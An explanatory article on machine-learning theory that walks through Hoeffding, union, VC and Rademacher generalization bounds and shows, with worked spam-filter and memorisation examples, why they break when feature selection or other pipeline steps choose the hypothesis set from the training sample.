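# Generalization bounds when the hypothesis set is chosen from the training sample

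## What a generalization bound promises and assumes

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a predictor can perform on new data than on its training data. Practitioners can measure training performance but care about performance on new data, and a flexible enough learner can score perfectly on the training data yet be useless on other data. A bound states conditions under which training performance is still good evidence of performance on new data.

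The best-known generalization bounds use VC dimension or Rademacher complexity to measure the complexity of a set of candidate predictors, and they assume that the practitioner fixed this set before seeing the data. In *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) point out that engineers commonly use the training sample to choose the set as well, for instance when they select features or a normalisation, and that the standard bounds then do not apply directly. Researchers have proposed substitutes since the late 1990s, but judging them requires knowing what the standard bounds guarantee and assume.

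### Sample, loss and gap

Suppose a mail provider wants a filter that labels messages as spam or not spam, and has 1,000 messages that people have already labelled. These messages form the training sample S, of size m = 1,000. Each example z in S pairs an input (the message) with its correct label. A hypothesis h is any rule that assigns a label to every possible message. The loss L(h, z) measures how badly h does on example z, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a filter, a natural choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

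Averaging the loss over the training sample gives the training error, and averaging it over the unknown distribution of messages gives the risk:

R̂_S(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h, z_i)

R(h) = E_z [L(h, z)]

The provider can compute the training error R̂_S(h) but not the risk R(h). The generalization gap is the risk minus the training error, so a positive gap means the filter looked better in training than it really is.

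Everything that follows assumes that the examples in S are drawn independently from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, illustrates a failure of the second assumption with a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but accuracy can change dramatically. The bounds discussed here don't cover that case, or that of a spam filter after spammers have changed their habits.

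Under these assumptions a typical bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + ε". The probability is over the draw of the sample, since the risk of a given h is a fixed number. As Seldin stresses, the bound means that the training error underestimates the risk by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the samples that one might have drawn. One cannot tell from the sample itself whether it is one of these. Because no loss exceeds 1, a bound whose right-hand side is 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible value of the risk.

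### One predictor, then a thousand

Imagine that an engineer writes down a single rule before opening the labelled messages, say "flag anything that contains a shortened link". The losses of this rule on the 1,000 messages are independent draws with mean R(h), so judging the rule is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from 1,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, puts the chance that such an average falls short of its mean by ε or more at no more than e^(−2mε²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

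R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039. If the rule mislabels 80 of the 1,000 messages, its training error is 0.080 and the engineer can claim a risk of at most 0.119. Halving the added term would take four times as many messages.

The argument depends on the engineer choosing the rule before opening the labelled messages. If a rule is chosen independently of S, messages in the sample are interchangeable with future messages, so the rule's training error equals its risk on average. If the engineer instead tries many rules and keeps the one that did best on S, the messages are no longer interchangeable, because a different sample might have led to a different choice. For example, suppose 1,000 filters label messages by tossing fair coins, so that each has risk 0.5. On a sample of 1,000 messages, about seven of the filters will have a training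 error more than 0.039 below their risk, and the lowest training error will typically be near 0.45. An engineer who picked the filter with the lowest error and quoted the single-rule bound for it would be making a false claim.

The union bound repairs this. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So for a set of M hypotheses one applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of them with δ/M in place of δ, and the chances of failure add up to no more than δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the set satisfies

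R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √(ln(M/δ) / 2m).

For 1,000 predictors the added term is 0.070, wide enough to take in the lucky coin-tosser. For a million it is still only 0.092, because M enters through its logarithm. (There is a faster rate for an easy case. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that if some member of the set makes no errors at all and the learner returns a hypothesis with zero training error, the risk is at most ln(M/δ)/m, here 0.010.)

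Some hypothesis sets are too large for the union bound to be useful, even though the bound depends only on the logarithm of the set's size. Seldin considers a learner that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2m students, the sample contains m draws from them, and the hypothesis set contains all 2^(2m) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs. Some hypothesis always fits the sample perfectly. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and on those the learner can only guess, so its expected risk is at least ¼. The union bound is consistent with this, since its added term is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83, however large m is. The term doesn't shrink because the logarithm of the set's size grows in proportion to the sample size.

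### Infinite sets

Most practical learners choose from infinitely many candidates. For example, a linear filter compares a weighted sum of message features with a threshold, and the weights can be any real numbers. The union bound over such a set is infinite.

VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, gets around this by counting labellings instead of hypotheses. Two classifiers that assign the same labels to a finite set of inputs are indistinguishable on those inputs, so only the number of different labellings the hypothesis set can produce matters. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the hypothesis set can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers with k features have VC dimension k + 1. Once the sample size m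 exceeds d, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For lines and 1,000 points, this limit is about 744 million, far fewer than the 2^1000 conceivable labellings.

Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, states the resulting bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a set of VC dimension d satisfies

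R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √(2d ln(em/d) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

For linear filters, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to the following.

| Features | VC dimension | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.241 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.387 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.676 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.854 |
| 200 | 201 | 1.062 (vacuous) |

These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hoped to certify a filter with a few hundred features. They also vary by textbook. Seldin's version of the VC bound has larger constants and gives 0.46 where Mohri's gives 0.241. Both theorems are valid, and the difference comes only from how tight the counting is in each proof.

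For linear classifiers, VC dimension nearly equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold in general. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that take the sign of sin(ax), which have one adjustable parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

VC dimension considers the worst possible placement of the points. Rademacher complexity looks at the points one actually has. Attach to each example an independent random sign σ_i, plus or minus with equal chance, and ask how well the losses of the best-matching hypothesis line up with the signs:

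Rad_S(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ σ_i L(h, z_i) ].

The signs split the sample at random into two groups. The complexity is high if, for most splits, some hypothesis does badly on the plus group and well on the minus group, which is just the pattern of a predictor that does well on seen examples and badly on unseen ones. A set with a single hypothesis has complexity 0, since its losses cannot adapt to the signs. A set of classifiers that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity ½. This quantity is the empirical Rademacher complexity, and its average over all samples of size m is the Rademacher complexity, Rad_m(H). Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar prove in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

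R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_m(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

For a single hypothesis, the bound reduces exactly to Hoeffding's. It should be vacuous for a set that can fit every labelling, and it is, because the complexity term is then 2 × ½ = 1.

The coefficient on the complexity depends on how complexity is defined, so checking a guarantee requires matching the two. The coefficient is 2 for the complexity of the losses, as defined above. For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, one can instead measure the complexity of the outputs, which is twice as large, and the coefficient becomes 1. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) includes another factor of 2 and an absolute value in the definition, and its bound for classifiers has the coefficient ½. Using one paper's definition with another's theorem can halve or double the main term.

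Both measures tend to fail in the same way for modern neural networks. Zhao recounts experiments in which deep networks, under ordinary training, fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. A set that can do this has a Rademacher complexity near ½, and the bound is close to 1 whatever the real labels are. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) therefore consider bounds over a network's whole parameter space hopeless and study the much smaller region that training visits. That region depends on the data, so bounds that assume a fixed hypothesis set do not directly apply to it.

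### What the data may choose

The bounds for more than one hypothesis are uniform bounds. They limit the largest gap in the whole set:

sup over h in H of [R(h) − R̂_S(h)] ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality alone gives, for each h, a large collection of good samples, but the collection differs from one h to the next. A uniform bound reverses the order of the quantifiers and gives one collection of good samples that works for every h in H. Once S belongs to that collection, the learner may choose from H in any way, whether by minimising the training error or by letting an engineer who has studied every message choose by taste. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the member with the largest gap. So the common worry that "we used the training data to choose the model" is not, by itself, an objection to a VC or Rademacher bound, because these bounds are designed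 to allow that choice.

These bounds do not permit choosing H after seeing S. The statement "with probability at least 1 − δ over S" refers to a particular set, which must be fixed before S is drawn. If the engineer reads the labelled messages, selects the ten words that best separate spam from the rest, and fits a linear filter on those ten, the figure of 0.387 in the table does not apply. It holds for linear filters on any ten words, provided the engineer chose them before seeing the sample.

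Empirical Rademacher complexity invites a mistake at this point, because it is computed from S. The textbook chapter gives a second form of the theorem that uses it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 Rad_S(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

Mohri's slides describe this form as "data-dependent", and a practitioner can indeed evaluate the right-hand side on the sample in hand, but the set H is still fixed. The sample only serves to estimate Rad_m(H), a property of the fixed set and the distribution. The estimate is reliable because changing one example moves Rad_S(H) by at most 1/m, but using it makes the last term larger, 0.129 instead of 0.039 for the running numbers. Leroux and colleagues use "data-dependent" in their title for bounds on sets that vary with the sample. A reader who meets the phrase "data-dependent bound" therefore has to check whether it refers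 to the estimate of complexity or to the set.

One can compute the formula for a hypothesis set chosen from the sample, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the result bounds the true risk. Foster and colleagues remark in a footnote that the definition of Rademacher complexity remains valid for such sets, although it normally assumes a fixed one. For example, suppose the hypothesis set contains only a memorising rule h, which is right on every training input and wrong on every other input. The training error is 0, and so is the empirical Rademacher complexity, because every loss on the sample is 0. The formula then gives 0.129, but the true risk is 1 if new messages never repeat old ones.

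### Learning in two stages

To describe such cases, Foster and colleagues split learning into two stages. On receiving S, the algorithm settles on a hypothesis set H_S. It then picks its output h_S from H_S:

S → H_S → h_S.

In the spam example, H_S consists of the linear filters on the ten selected words, and h_S is the one with the fitted weights.

This description includes two familiar theories as extreme cases. If H_S is the same set H for every possible sample, the uniform bounds above apply. If H_S contains only h_S, the first stage alone determines the output, and we study the algorithm itself through algorithmic stability, which is based on how much the output changes when a single example changes rather than on how rich a set is. An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one training example changes the loss of its output by at most β on every possible test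 point. Zhao shows that the average gap is then at most β in size. The memorising rule is as unstable as possible, because taking a message out of the sample raises the loss on that message from 0 to 1.

The same pipeline can be described in several ways, and the split depends partly on the description. The ten-word filter fits the scheme with H_S as above. We can also define H as all linear filters on any ten words from a vocabulary fixed in advance. This set does not depend on S, so a uniform bound is valid for it, but the set is far larger, which increases the penalty. Or we can treat the whole procedure, including word selection, as a single algorithm with a single output, and try to prove that it is stable. This can be hard when swapping one message can replace a word in the list.

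Sets that vary with the sample and still contain many hypotheses lie between the two ends. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, extend the scheme to randomized algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, where H_S can be the whole sequence of models that a training run passes through. They recover the same two special cases, the constant set and the set with one member, and note that the classical Rademacher techniques no longer work for the sets in between.

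## Where the proof fails when the sample chooses the hypothesis set

The memorising rule is easiest to study in a concrete case. Suppose that inputs come from a continuous distribution, say the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and that the correct label of every input is 1. A learner stores its m training inputs and outputs the classifier

h_S(x) = 1 if x is one of the inputs in S, and 0 otherwise.

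As before, the training error is 0 and the risk is 1, since a new input matches a stored one with probability 0. The task is trivial because the classifier that always outputs 1 has risk 0.

Here H_S contains only h_S. One classifier cannot label a point both ways, so the VC dimension of H_S is 0, and its Rademacher complexity is 0 as for any single hypothesis. Anyone who puts these values into the standard bounds, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, gets

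R(h_S) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.039.

A valid bound may fail on up to 5% of samples. This one fails on all of them.

A milder rule makes the error harder to notice. Suppose the classifier answers 1 everywhere except in a region that contains 10% of new inputs, where it memorises the training examples. The training error is still 0 and the formula still gives 0.039, but the true risk is 0.10. An engineer who had just seen a perfect training score would find nothing suspicious in a claimed risk of at most 3.9%.

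### The Rademacher proof

The largest gap in the hypothesis set is Φ(S) = sup over h of [R(h) − R̂_S(h)]. The standard proof, which an appendix to *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) attributes to two classical arguments, first uses McDiarmid's inequality to show that Φ(S) is rarely much above its average over samples. It then uses symmetrization to show that this average is at most 2 Rad_m(H).

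McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions of independent examples. If replacing any one example changes the function by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function exceeds its mean by no more than c√(m ln(1/δ) / 2). For a fixed hypothesis set, replacing one example does not change any risk R(h) and changes each training error by at most 1/m, so the largest gap between risk and training error also changes by at most 1/m. Setting c = 1/m gives the familiar 0.039.

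When the set depends on the sample, replacing an example also replaces H_S with another set H_S'. Foster and colleagues separate the two effects by writing the change in Φ as the sum of two differences:

[sup over H_S of (R − R̂_S)] − [sup over H_S of (R − R̂_S')]

[sup over H_S of (R − R̂_S')] − [sup over H_S' of (R − R̂_S')]

The first difference comes from changing the sample while the set stays fixed, so it is at most 1/m as before. The second comes from changing the set on a fixed sample and, without a further assumption about how much the set can change, is bounded only by the range of the loss, so c can be as large as 1. The term that McDiarmid's inequality adds is then 38.7 instead of 0.039.

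A learner that memorises on only some samples shows this failure, unlike one that always memorises, whose gap is 1 on every sample. Suppose the learner outputs the memorising rule when an even number of training inputs are below ½, and the constant classifier that always answers 1 when the number is odd. Moving one input across ½ then changes the gap from 0 to 1 or back. The two cases are equally likely, so the average gap is ½. If McDiarmid's inequality applied with c = 1/m, the gap would be below 0.539 on at least 95% of samples, but it is 1 on half of them. So a correct bound on the average gap would not give a guarantee for the sample in hand. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, face the same problem with algorithms that output a single hypothesis. Because the output may be highly unstable, they prove their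 high-probability bound separately instead of deriving it from the bound on the average.

**The ghost sample.** The next line of the proof replaces the unknown risk with the error on a ghost sample T, a second set of m examples that the learner never sees:

E_S [Φ(S)] ≤ E_S,T [ sup over h in H_S of (R̂_T(h) − R̂_S(h)) ].

This line still holds for a data-dependent set. Once S is given, H_S is fixed and T is independent of it, so the average of R̂_T(h) over ghost samples is R(h) for every h in H_S. Taking the supremum separately for each T can only increase the right-hand side.

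Foster and colleagues prove a version for probabilities, mainly to check that the dependence on S does no harm. If mε² ≥ 2, then

P[Φ(S) > ε] ≤ 2 P[ sup over h in H_S of (R̂_T(h) − R̂_S(h)) > ε/2 ].

Their proof picks a hypothesis in H_S whose gap is the largest, or arbitrarily close to it, and bounds the probability that a ghost sample would reveal that gap. Suppose the gap exceeds 0.2 and m = 1,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound deviations, the ghost error is below the risk by 0.1 or more with probability at most 0.025. Otherwise, the ghost error exceeds the training error by more than 0.1. The factor 2 in the inequality covers the worst case allowed by the condition mε² ≥ 2, in which the ghost sample reveals the gap only half the time.

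Foster and colleagues credit the observation to a 2001 paper by Yoram Gat and to Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002), in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*. It also appears in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023), which addresses a different problem, training examples that depend on one another. That paper notes that Vapnik's proof of this step applies a concentration inequality only to the ghost sample. How the training sample produced the hypothesis therefore doesn't matter here.

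For the memorising rule, the ghost error is 1 and the training error is 0, so the right-hand side of the inequality for the average is 1. The proof gives the correct answer up to this point.

**Swapping examples.** Write z_i for the examples in S and t_i for those in T. Since all of them are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging z_i with t_i changes no probabilities. For a fixed set H, the exchange only reverses the sign of one term in the sum. The proof can therefore exchange each pair or leave it alone according to a random sign σ_i:

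E_S,T [ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ (L(h, t_i) − L(h, z_i)) ]
= E_S,T,σ [ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ σ_i (L(h, t_i) − L(h, z_i)) ].

The equality fails if we replace H with H_S on both sides. Exchanging z_i and t_i puts t_i into the training sample, and the learner would have built a different hypothesis set from that sample. Let S_σ be the sample that contains z_i when σ_i is plus and t_i when σ_i is minus. The correct right-hand side has a supremum over H_{S_σ}, so the hypothesis set depends on the signs, which are supposed to be random and independent of it.

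The memorising rule shows the size of the mistake. Each pair contributes the following term to the sum.

| Sign σ_i | Term if the set stays H_S | Term if the set is H_{S_σ} |
|---|---|---|
| plus | +1 | +1 |
| minus | −1 | +1 |

If the set is rebuilt after each exchange, the rule is right on whichever example of the pair is in the training sample and wrong on the other. Every term is then +1, and the average equals the true gap of 1. This line of the proof instead leaves the set at H_S, so the terms cancel on average and the sum is 0.

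The last line splits the sum into one part with the ghost examples and one with the training examples. For a fixed set, each part is at most Rad_m(H), which gives the bound 2 Rad_m(H). For a data-dependent set, the split is still valid, but both parts involve H_{S_σ}, and the usual complexity of H_S does not bound them. In the ghost part, the memorising rule has loss 1 on t_i when σ_i is plus and loss 0 when it is minus. The sum therefore counts the plus signs, and dividing by m gives ½ on average. The other part is also ½, so the total is 1. Foster and colleagues define Rademacher complexity for data-dependent sets as the average for the ghost part, with the set rebuilt for every pattern of signs. Under this definition the memorising rule has complexity ½, whereas the usual formula gives 0.

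Authors use "symmetrization lemma" for different statements, so two correct claims about data-dependent sets can seem to contradict each other. Foster and colleagues write that the standard symmetrization lemma holds for such sets, meaning the ghost-sample inequality. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, write that the lemma does not hold for them, meaning the whole inequality E[Φ(S)] ≤ 2 Rad_m(H), which includes the swap.

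For a fixed set, Rademacher complexity also bounds the gap from below. Dupuis and colleagues record that the largest absolute gap is on average at least ½ Rad_m(H) − 1/(2√m). If a fixed set can fit every labelling of 1,000 examples, its complexity is ½, so the largest gap between training and true error is at least 0.234 on average. Low complexity is therefore nearly equivalent to a small gap for fixed sets, and practitioners understandably read it that way. That reading fails for the memorising rule, which has the lowest possible complexity and the largest possible gap.

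The version of the bound that uses the empirical complexity Rad_S(H) has the same weaknesses. Its proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to a quantity that also includes the complexity on the sample. When the hypothesis set is fixed, changing one example changes this quantity by at most 3/m, but this limit also fails if the set can change with the sample.

### The VC proof

The classical VC proof begins with the ghost-sample inequality for probabilities and does not use McDiarmid's inequality. It holds the 2m examples of the double sample fixed and treats only the split into S and T as random. For a fixed hypothesis h, a random split seldom puts many more of h's errors into T than into S. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that R̂_T(h) − R̂_S(h) exceeds ε/2 by e^(−mε²/8).

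The union bound again has to cover each labelling only once. If the hypothesis set produces N different labellings of the double sample, then

P[Φ(S) > ε] ≤ 2N e^(−mε²/8),

and Sauer's lemma limits N to (2em/d)^d for a fixed set of VC dimension d.

This argument assumes that the list of labellings is the same for every split, but a data-dependent set has a separate list for each split. Suppose m = 2 and the double sample is a, b, c and d. There are six ways to choose the two training inputs, and the memorising rule behaves as follows.

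| Training inputs | Ghost inputs | Labels given to a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | c, d | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| a, c | b, d | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| a, d | b, c | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| b, c | a, d | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| b, d | a, c | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| c, d | a, b | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Each H_S produces one labelling, so counting the labellings of H_S alone gives N = 1. For m = 1,000, the formula would then put the probability of a gap above ½ at no more than 5 × 10^(−14), but the actual probability is 1.

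The claim about a fixed hypothesis remains correct. The labelling 1, 1, 0, 0 has both of its errors in the ghost sample for only one of the six splits, so the probability of this is 1/6. But the labelling the learner outputs depends on the split, and it always has both of its errors in the ghost sample. The union bound therefore has to include all six labellings, each with probability 1/6, which gives a bound of 1.

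For m = 1,000 there are about 2 × 10^600 splits, each with its own labelling. With N that large, the right-hand side of the VC inequality is far above 1 for every possible ε, as it should be for this rule. The naive argument therefore fails because it counts too few labellings. Cannon and colleagues keep the double sample but replace the usual count with one adapted to data-dependent classes.

### The union of all possible sets

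The crudest way to repair both proofs is to replace H_S with H̄, the union of H_S over all possible samples S of size m. The standard bounds apply to H̄ because it does not depend on the observed sample, and they cover the learner's output because H̄ always contains it.

For the memorising rule, H̄ contains every classifier that answers 1 on up to m chosen points and 0 elsewhere. H̄ can label any m points in every possible way. For example, a training sample with three of those points and m − 3 inputs outside the set gives a classifier that labels only those three points 1. No classifier in H̄ can label m + 1 points 1, so the VC dimension of H̄ is exactly m. The VC bound adds √2 + 0.039, or 1.453, to the training error. The Rademacher complexity of H̄ is ½, and the corresponding bound adds 1.039. Both bounds are true but vacuous, because the error rate cannot exceed 1. A larger sample would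 not help, because the VC dimension grows with the sample size.

In other cases, taking the union barely loosens the bound. Suppose an engineer subtracts the sample average from each of ten features and then fits a linear filter whose boundary must pass through the new origin. For a given sample, such filters have VC dimension 10. The union over all samples lies within the set of all linear filters on the ten features, which has VC dimension 11. With m = 1,000, the added term rises from 0.374 to 0.387. Only the larger figure is valid here, because the smaller one assumes a hypothesis set that doesn't depend on the training data.

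The result can also depend on how one measures the union's complexity. For the earlier rule that memorises only in a region containing 10% of new inputs, the union still has VC dimension m, because one can place all m points inside that region. Rademacher complexity depends on the sampled points, and only about a tenth of them fall there. The union's Rademacher complexity is 0.05, and the resulting bound of 0.139 is valid and fairly close to the true risk of 0.10.

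Foster and colleagues warn that the union can be very rich and its bounds uninformative. A harmless variant of the memorising rule shows why. Let a classifier answer 1 everywhere except at the m points exactly 0.001 to the right of a training input, where it answers 0. With probability 1, no training input or new input is one of these points, so the training error, the risk and the gap are all 0. Yet the union of these classifiers can also label any m points in every possible way, so its VC and Rademacher bounds are as vacuous as those for the memorising rule. The union includes every hypothesis that can occur but omits which samples lead to it, and in this example only that omitted information distinguishes the variant, with a gap of 0, from the memorising rule, with a gap of 1.

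### Requirements for a valid replacement

The memorising rule is a quick test for any proposed bound. Its training error is 0 and its risk is 1 on every sample, so a valid bound must add at least 1 to the training error on all but a fraction δ of samples. If the bound adds less, either the theorem is false or the memorising rule violates one of the theorem's assumptions. In the second case, anyone using the theorem has to check that their actual pipeline satisfies that assumption, because it is what rules out memorising.

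The rule that memorises on every other count also illustrates the effect of the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, a valid bound may fail on 5% of all samples, which is a tenth of the samples on which this learner memorises. On the other nine tenths, the bound must allow a gap of 1. A bound on the average gap can be correct at ½, but it doesn't cover the gap of 1 on those samples.

A bound that always added 1 would pass both tests but be useless, so a replacement must also add little when the sample has little influence on the set. When H_S is the same for every sample, the replacement should reduce to the standard bound or something near it. Centring a feature on its sample average makes H_S depend only slightly on the sample. If the feature lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of 1,000 examples moves the average by at most 0.001. Even randomly exchanging about half the training sample with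 the ghost sample typically moves it by less than 0.02. The set H_{S_σ} in the swapping step is then nearly the same for all patterns of signs, and the standard argument is nearly right.

Leroux and colleagues find that almost all the recent bounds they survey follow one template. The gap is at most of the order of

√( (complexity of H_S + dependence of H_S on S + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

Under the memorising rule, H_S has complexity 0 but the gap stays at 1 as m grows. The dependence term must therefore grow at least in proportion to m, since otherwise the bound would shrink towards 0. For a fixed hypothesis set, the dependence term can be 0.

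No formula can compute that term from the training sample and the finished set alone. The engineer who selected ten words from the labelled messages might have found the same ten in a list published years earlier. The hypothesis set, the training error and every measure of complexity would be the same in both cases, but the figure of 0.387 would be valid only if the words came from the published list. Judging such a guarantee therefore requires knowing how the pipeline chose the set and what it would have chosen given other data.

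## Finding the choices in a training pipeline that depend on the sample

A training pipeline is the chain of steps that turns labelled examples into a finished predictor, and much of it runs before the final fit. According to *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for biomedical prediction, researchers often treat normalisation and predictor filtering as data cleaning rather than as parts of the model. These steps can matter as much as the fit for a generalization bound, because each can make the hypothesis set depend on the training sample.

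### The audit

The first step is to list every quantity or decision that came from the training sample before the final fit, including averages, cut-offs, selected words, tuned settings and choices a person made after looking at a plot. The list should go back to the raw data because, as Moscovich and Rosset (2019) point out in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, data has often been through several stages of processing by the time an analyst receives it. A step belongs on the list only if another sample could have led to another result. For example, dropping words that occur fewer than five times qualifies, but converting all messages to lower case doesn't, because the rule is the same for every sample.

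Next, write each quantity as a map from S to H_S. Usually the sample determines some quantity a(S), this fixes a transformation T_a of the inputs, and the learner then picks a predictor g from a family G that does not depend on the data:

H_S = { g(T_a(x)) : g in G }, with a = a(S).

Later steps in a training pipeline work on the output of earlier ones, so a step that doesn't use the labels directly still depends on them if an earlier step used them.

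The next step is to check, for each map, whether the computation used the labels and how much replacing one example can change the resulting set. Foster and colleagues measure this change by hypothesis set stability, written β. After the replacement, every hypothesis in the old set must have a partner in the new one whose loss is within β on every point. An engineer can get a first impression by replacing a few examples and rerunning the pipeline. A large change shows that the set is unstable, but small changes are only weak evidence of stability, since β has to hold for every possible sample.

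Common pipeline steps come out as follows. (PCA, or principal component analysis, replaces the features with a few combinations that have the greatest variance. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are.)

| Step | What the sample determines | H_S | Labels used? | Effect of replacing one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Mean and spread of each feature | Predictors on rescaled inputs | No | Small, unless a spread is near 0 |
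| Feature selection | A list of features | Predictors on those features | Usually | Often none, sometimes a new feature |
| PCA | A few directions | Predictors on the projected inputs | No | Small, unless variances nearly tie at the cut-off |
| Learned kernel | A similarity function | Predictors built from that kernel | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |
| Regularisation strength | A limit on the weights | Predictors within the limit | Usually | Often none, sometimes a jump to another setting |
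| Model family | Trees or linear rules, say | The chosen family | Usually | Often none, sometimes another family |
| Early stopping | Number of training steps | Models reachable in that many steps | Yes | Can change the stopping time and the models |
| Ensemble weights | The models to be averaged | Weighted averages of those models | Yes | Can change every model in the average |

In the ensemble row, the hypothesis set depends on the data because the models being averaged were trained on the same sample used to choose their weights. Choosing the weights is an ordinary choice within that set.

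The last step is to compare H_S with the set whose complexity the bound uses, because only choices that can take H_S outside that set are a problem. If the bound covers linear filters on all 50 features, an engineer can use the sample to choose ten of them without invalidating the bound, because every filter on those ten is also a filter on all 50 with the other 40 weights set to zero.

Writing out the map sometimes shows that a step doesn't make the hypothesis set depend on the sample. Suppose an engineer standardises each feature by subtracting its sample mean and dividing by its sample spread, then fits a linear filter with unrestricted weights and threshold. Any such filter is also a linear filter on the original features, with different weights and threshold, and vice versa. So H_S is the set of all linear filters, whatever the sample, and the standard bound applies. This no longer holds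 if the learner limits the size of the weights, because the filters allowed under a given limit then depend on the sample spreads.

The usual mistake with PCA is to count the components instead of the original features. Suppose an engineer reduces 50 features to ten components and fits a linear filter on those. With 1,000 examples, the VC bound for ten features adds 0.387 to the training error, but that bound is valid only if the components were fixed in advance. The filter is still linear in the original 50 features, so the same theorem gives a valid figure of 0.676.

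### Selecting one feature from pure noise

A case with nothing to learn shows how large the error can be. Suppose the labels of 100 examples are fair coin tosses, and each example has 10,000 binary features that are also coin tosses. Each feature and its negation can serve as predictors, so there are 20,000 candidates, all with a risk of 0.50. The engineer keeps the candidate that fits the labels best.

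One candidate makes 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that it makes 30 or fewer is about 0.000039, but among 20,000 candidates, the expected number with 30 or fewer errors is 0.79, and the expected number with 31 or fewer is 1.8. The best candidate typically makes 30 errors, for a training error of 0.30.

After the selection, H_S contains two predictors, the chosen feature and its negation. With δ = 0.05, an engineer who applies the union bound to those two gets

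0.30 + √(ln(2/0.05) / 200) = 0.30 + 0.136 = 0.436.

Counting all the candidates gives

0.30 + √(ln(20,000/0.05) / 200) = 0.30 + 0.254 = 0.554.

The first figure is below the true risk, and would be on almost every sample. The two-predictor bound fails whenever the best candidate makes 36 or fewer errors, and the probability that no candidate does this well is below 10^(−28). The bound for 20,000 predictors fails only if some candidate makes 24 or fewer errors, which happens on about 0.2% of samples, well below the permitted 5%. Its value of 0.554 is no better than the risk of guessing, as it should be when the labels are noise.

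The audit would have flagged this step on both questions, because the selection used the labels and is highly unstable. Replacing one example can change any candidate's error count by one, so a candidate within two errors of the selected one may overtake it. On a typical sample, about four candidates have 32 or fewer errors. The old and new features are unrelated and disagree on about half of all inputs, so β is 1, its maximum value.

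### A biased estimate and an invalid bound

Many people would check the noise feature with cross-validation instead of a bound. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the sample into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and averages the results over the ten choices of test part.

If the engineer selects the feature on all 100 examples first, training in each fold only determines whether to negate it. The feature makes 30 errors, so it is right on at least 60 of any 90 training examples. Training therefore never negates it, and the estimate is exactly 0.30. If the engineer instead repeats the selection in each fold, using only that fold's 90 training examples, the held-out labels don't affect the choice and the estimate averages 0.50.

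Moscovich and Rosset set out the general procedure. In each fold, learn every transformation from the training part alone, train the predictor on the transformed training part, and then apply the same transformation, without updating it, to the held-out part. Software such as scikit-learn's pipeline module automates this. But *fastml* (2026), which presents a package for the language R, notes that existing R tools make this separation optional and run leaky pipelines without a warning. (Leakage is the usual name for letting information from the held-out data influence training.)

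Moving the selection inside the folds corrects the estimate but doesn't make the bound of 0.436 valid, because the final predictor still comes from a set of two that the training sample determined. The bound of 0.554 was valid all along, even without held-out data. Cross-validation goes wrong when held-out examples influence training, whereas a bound computed on the training sample goes wrong when the sample influences the hypothesis set and the complexity term ignores this. So a check for leakage can't establish that a bound is valid. *LeakageDetector* (2025), for example, describes a tool that searches code for overlapping training and test sets, test data reused across evaluations, and preprocessing applied to both sets together. A pipeline could pass all these checks and still use the 0.436 bound.

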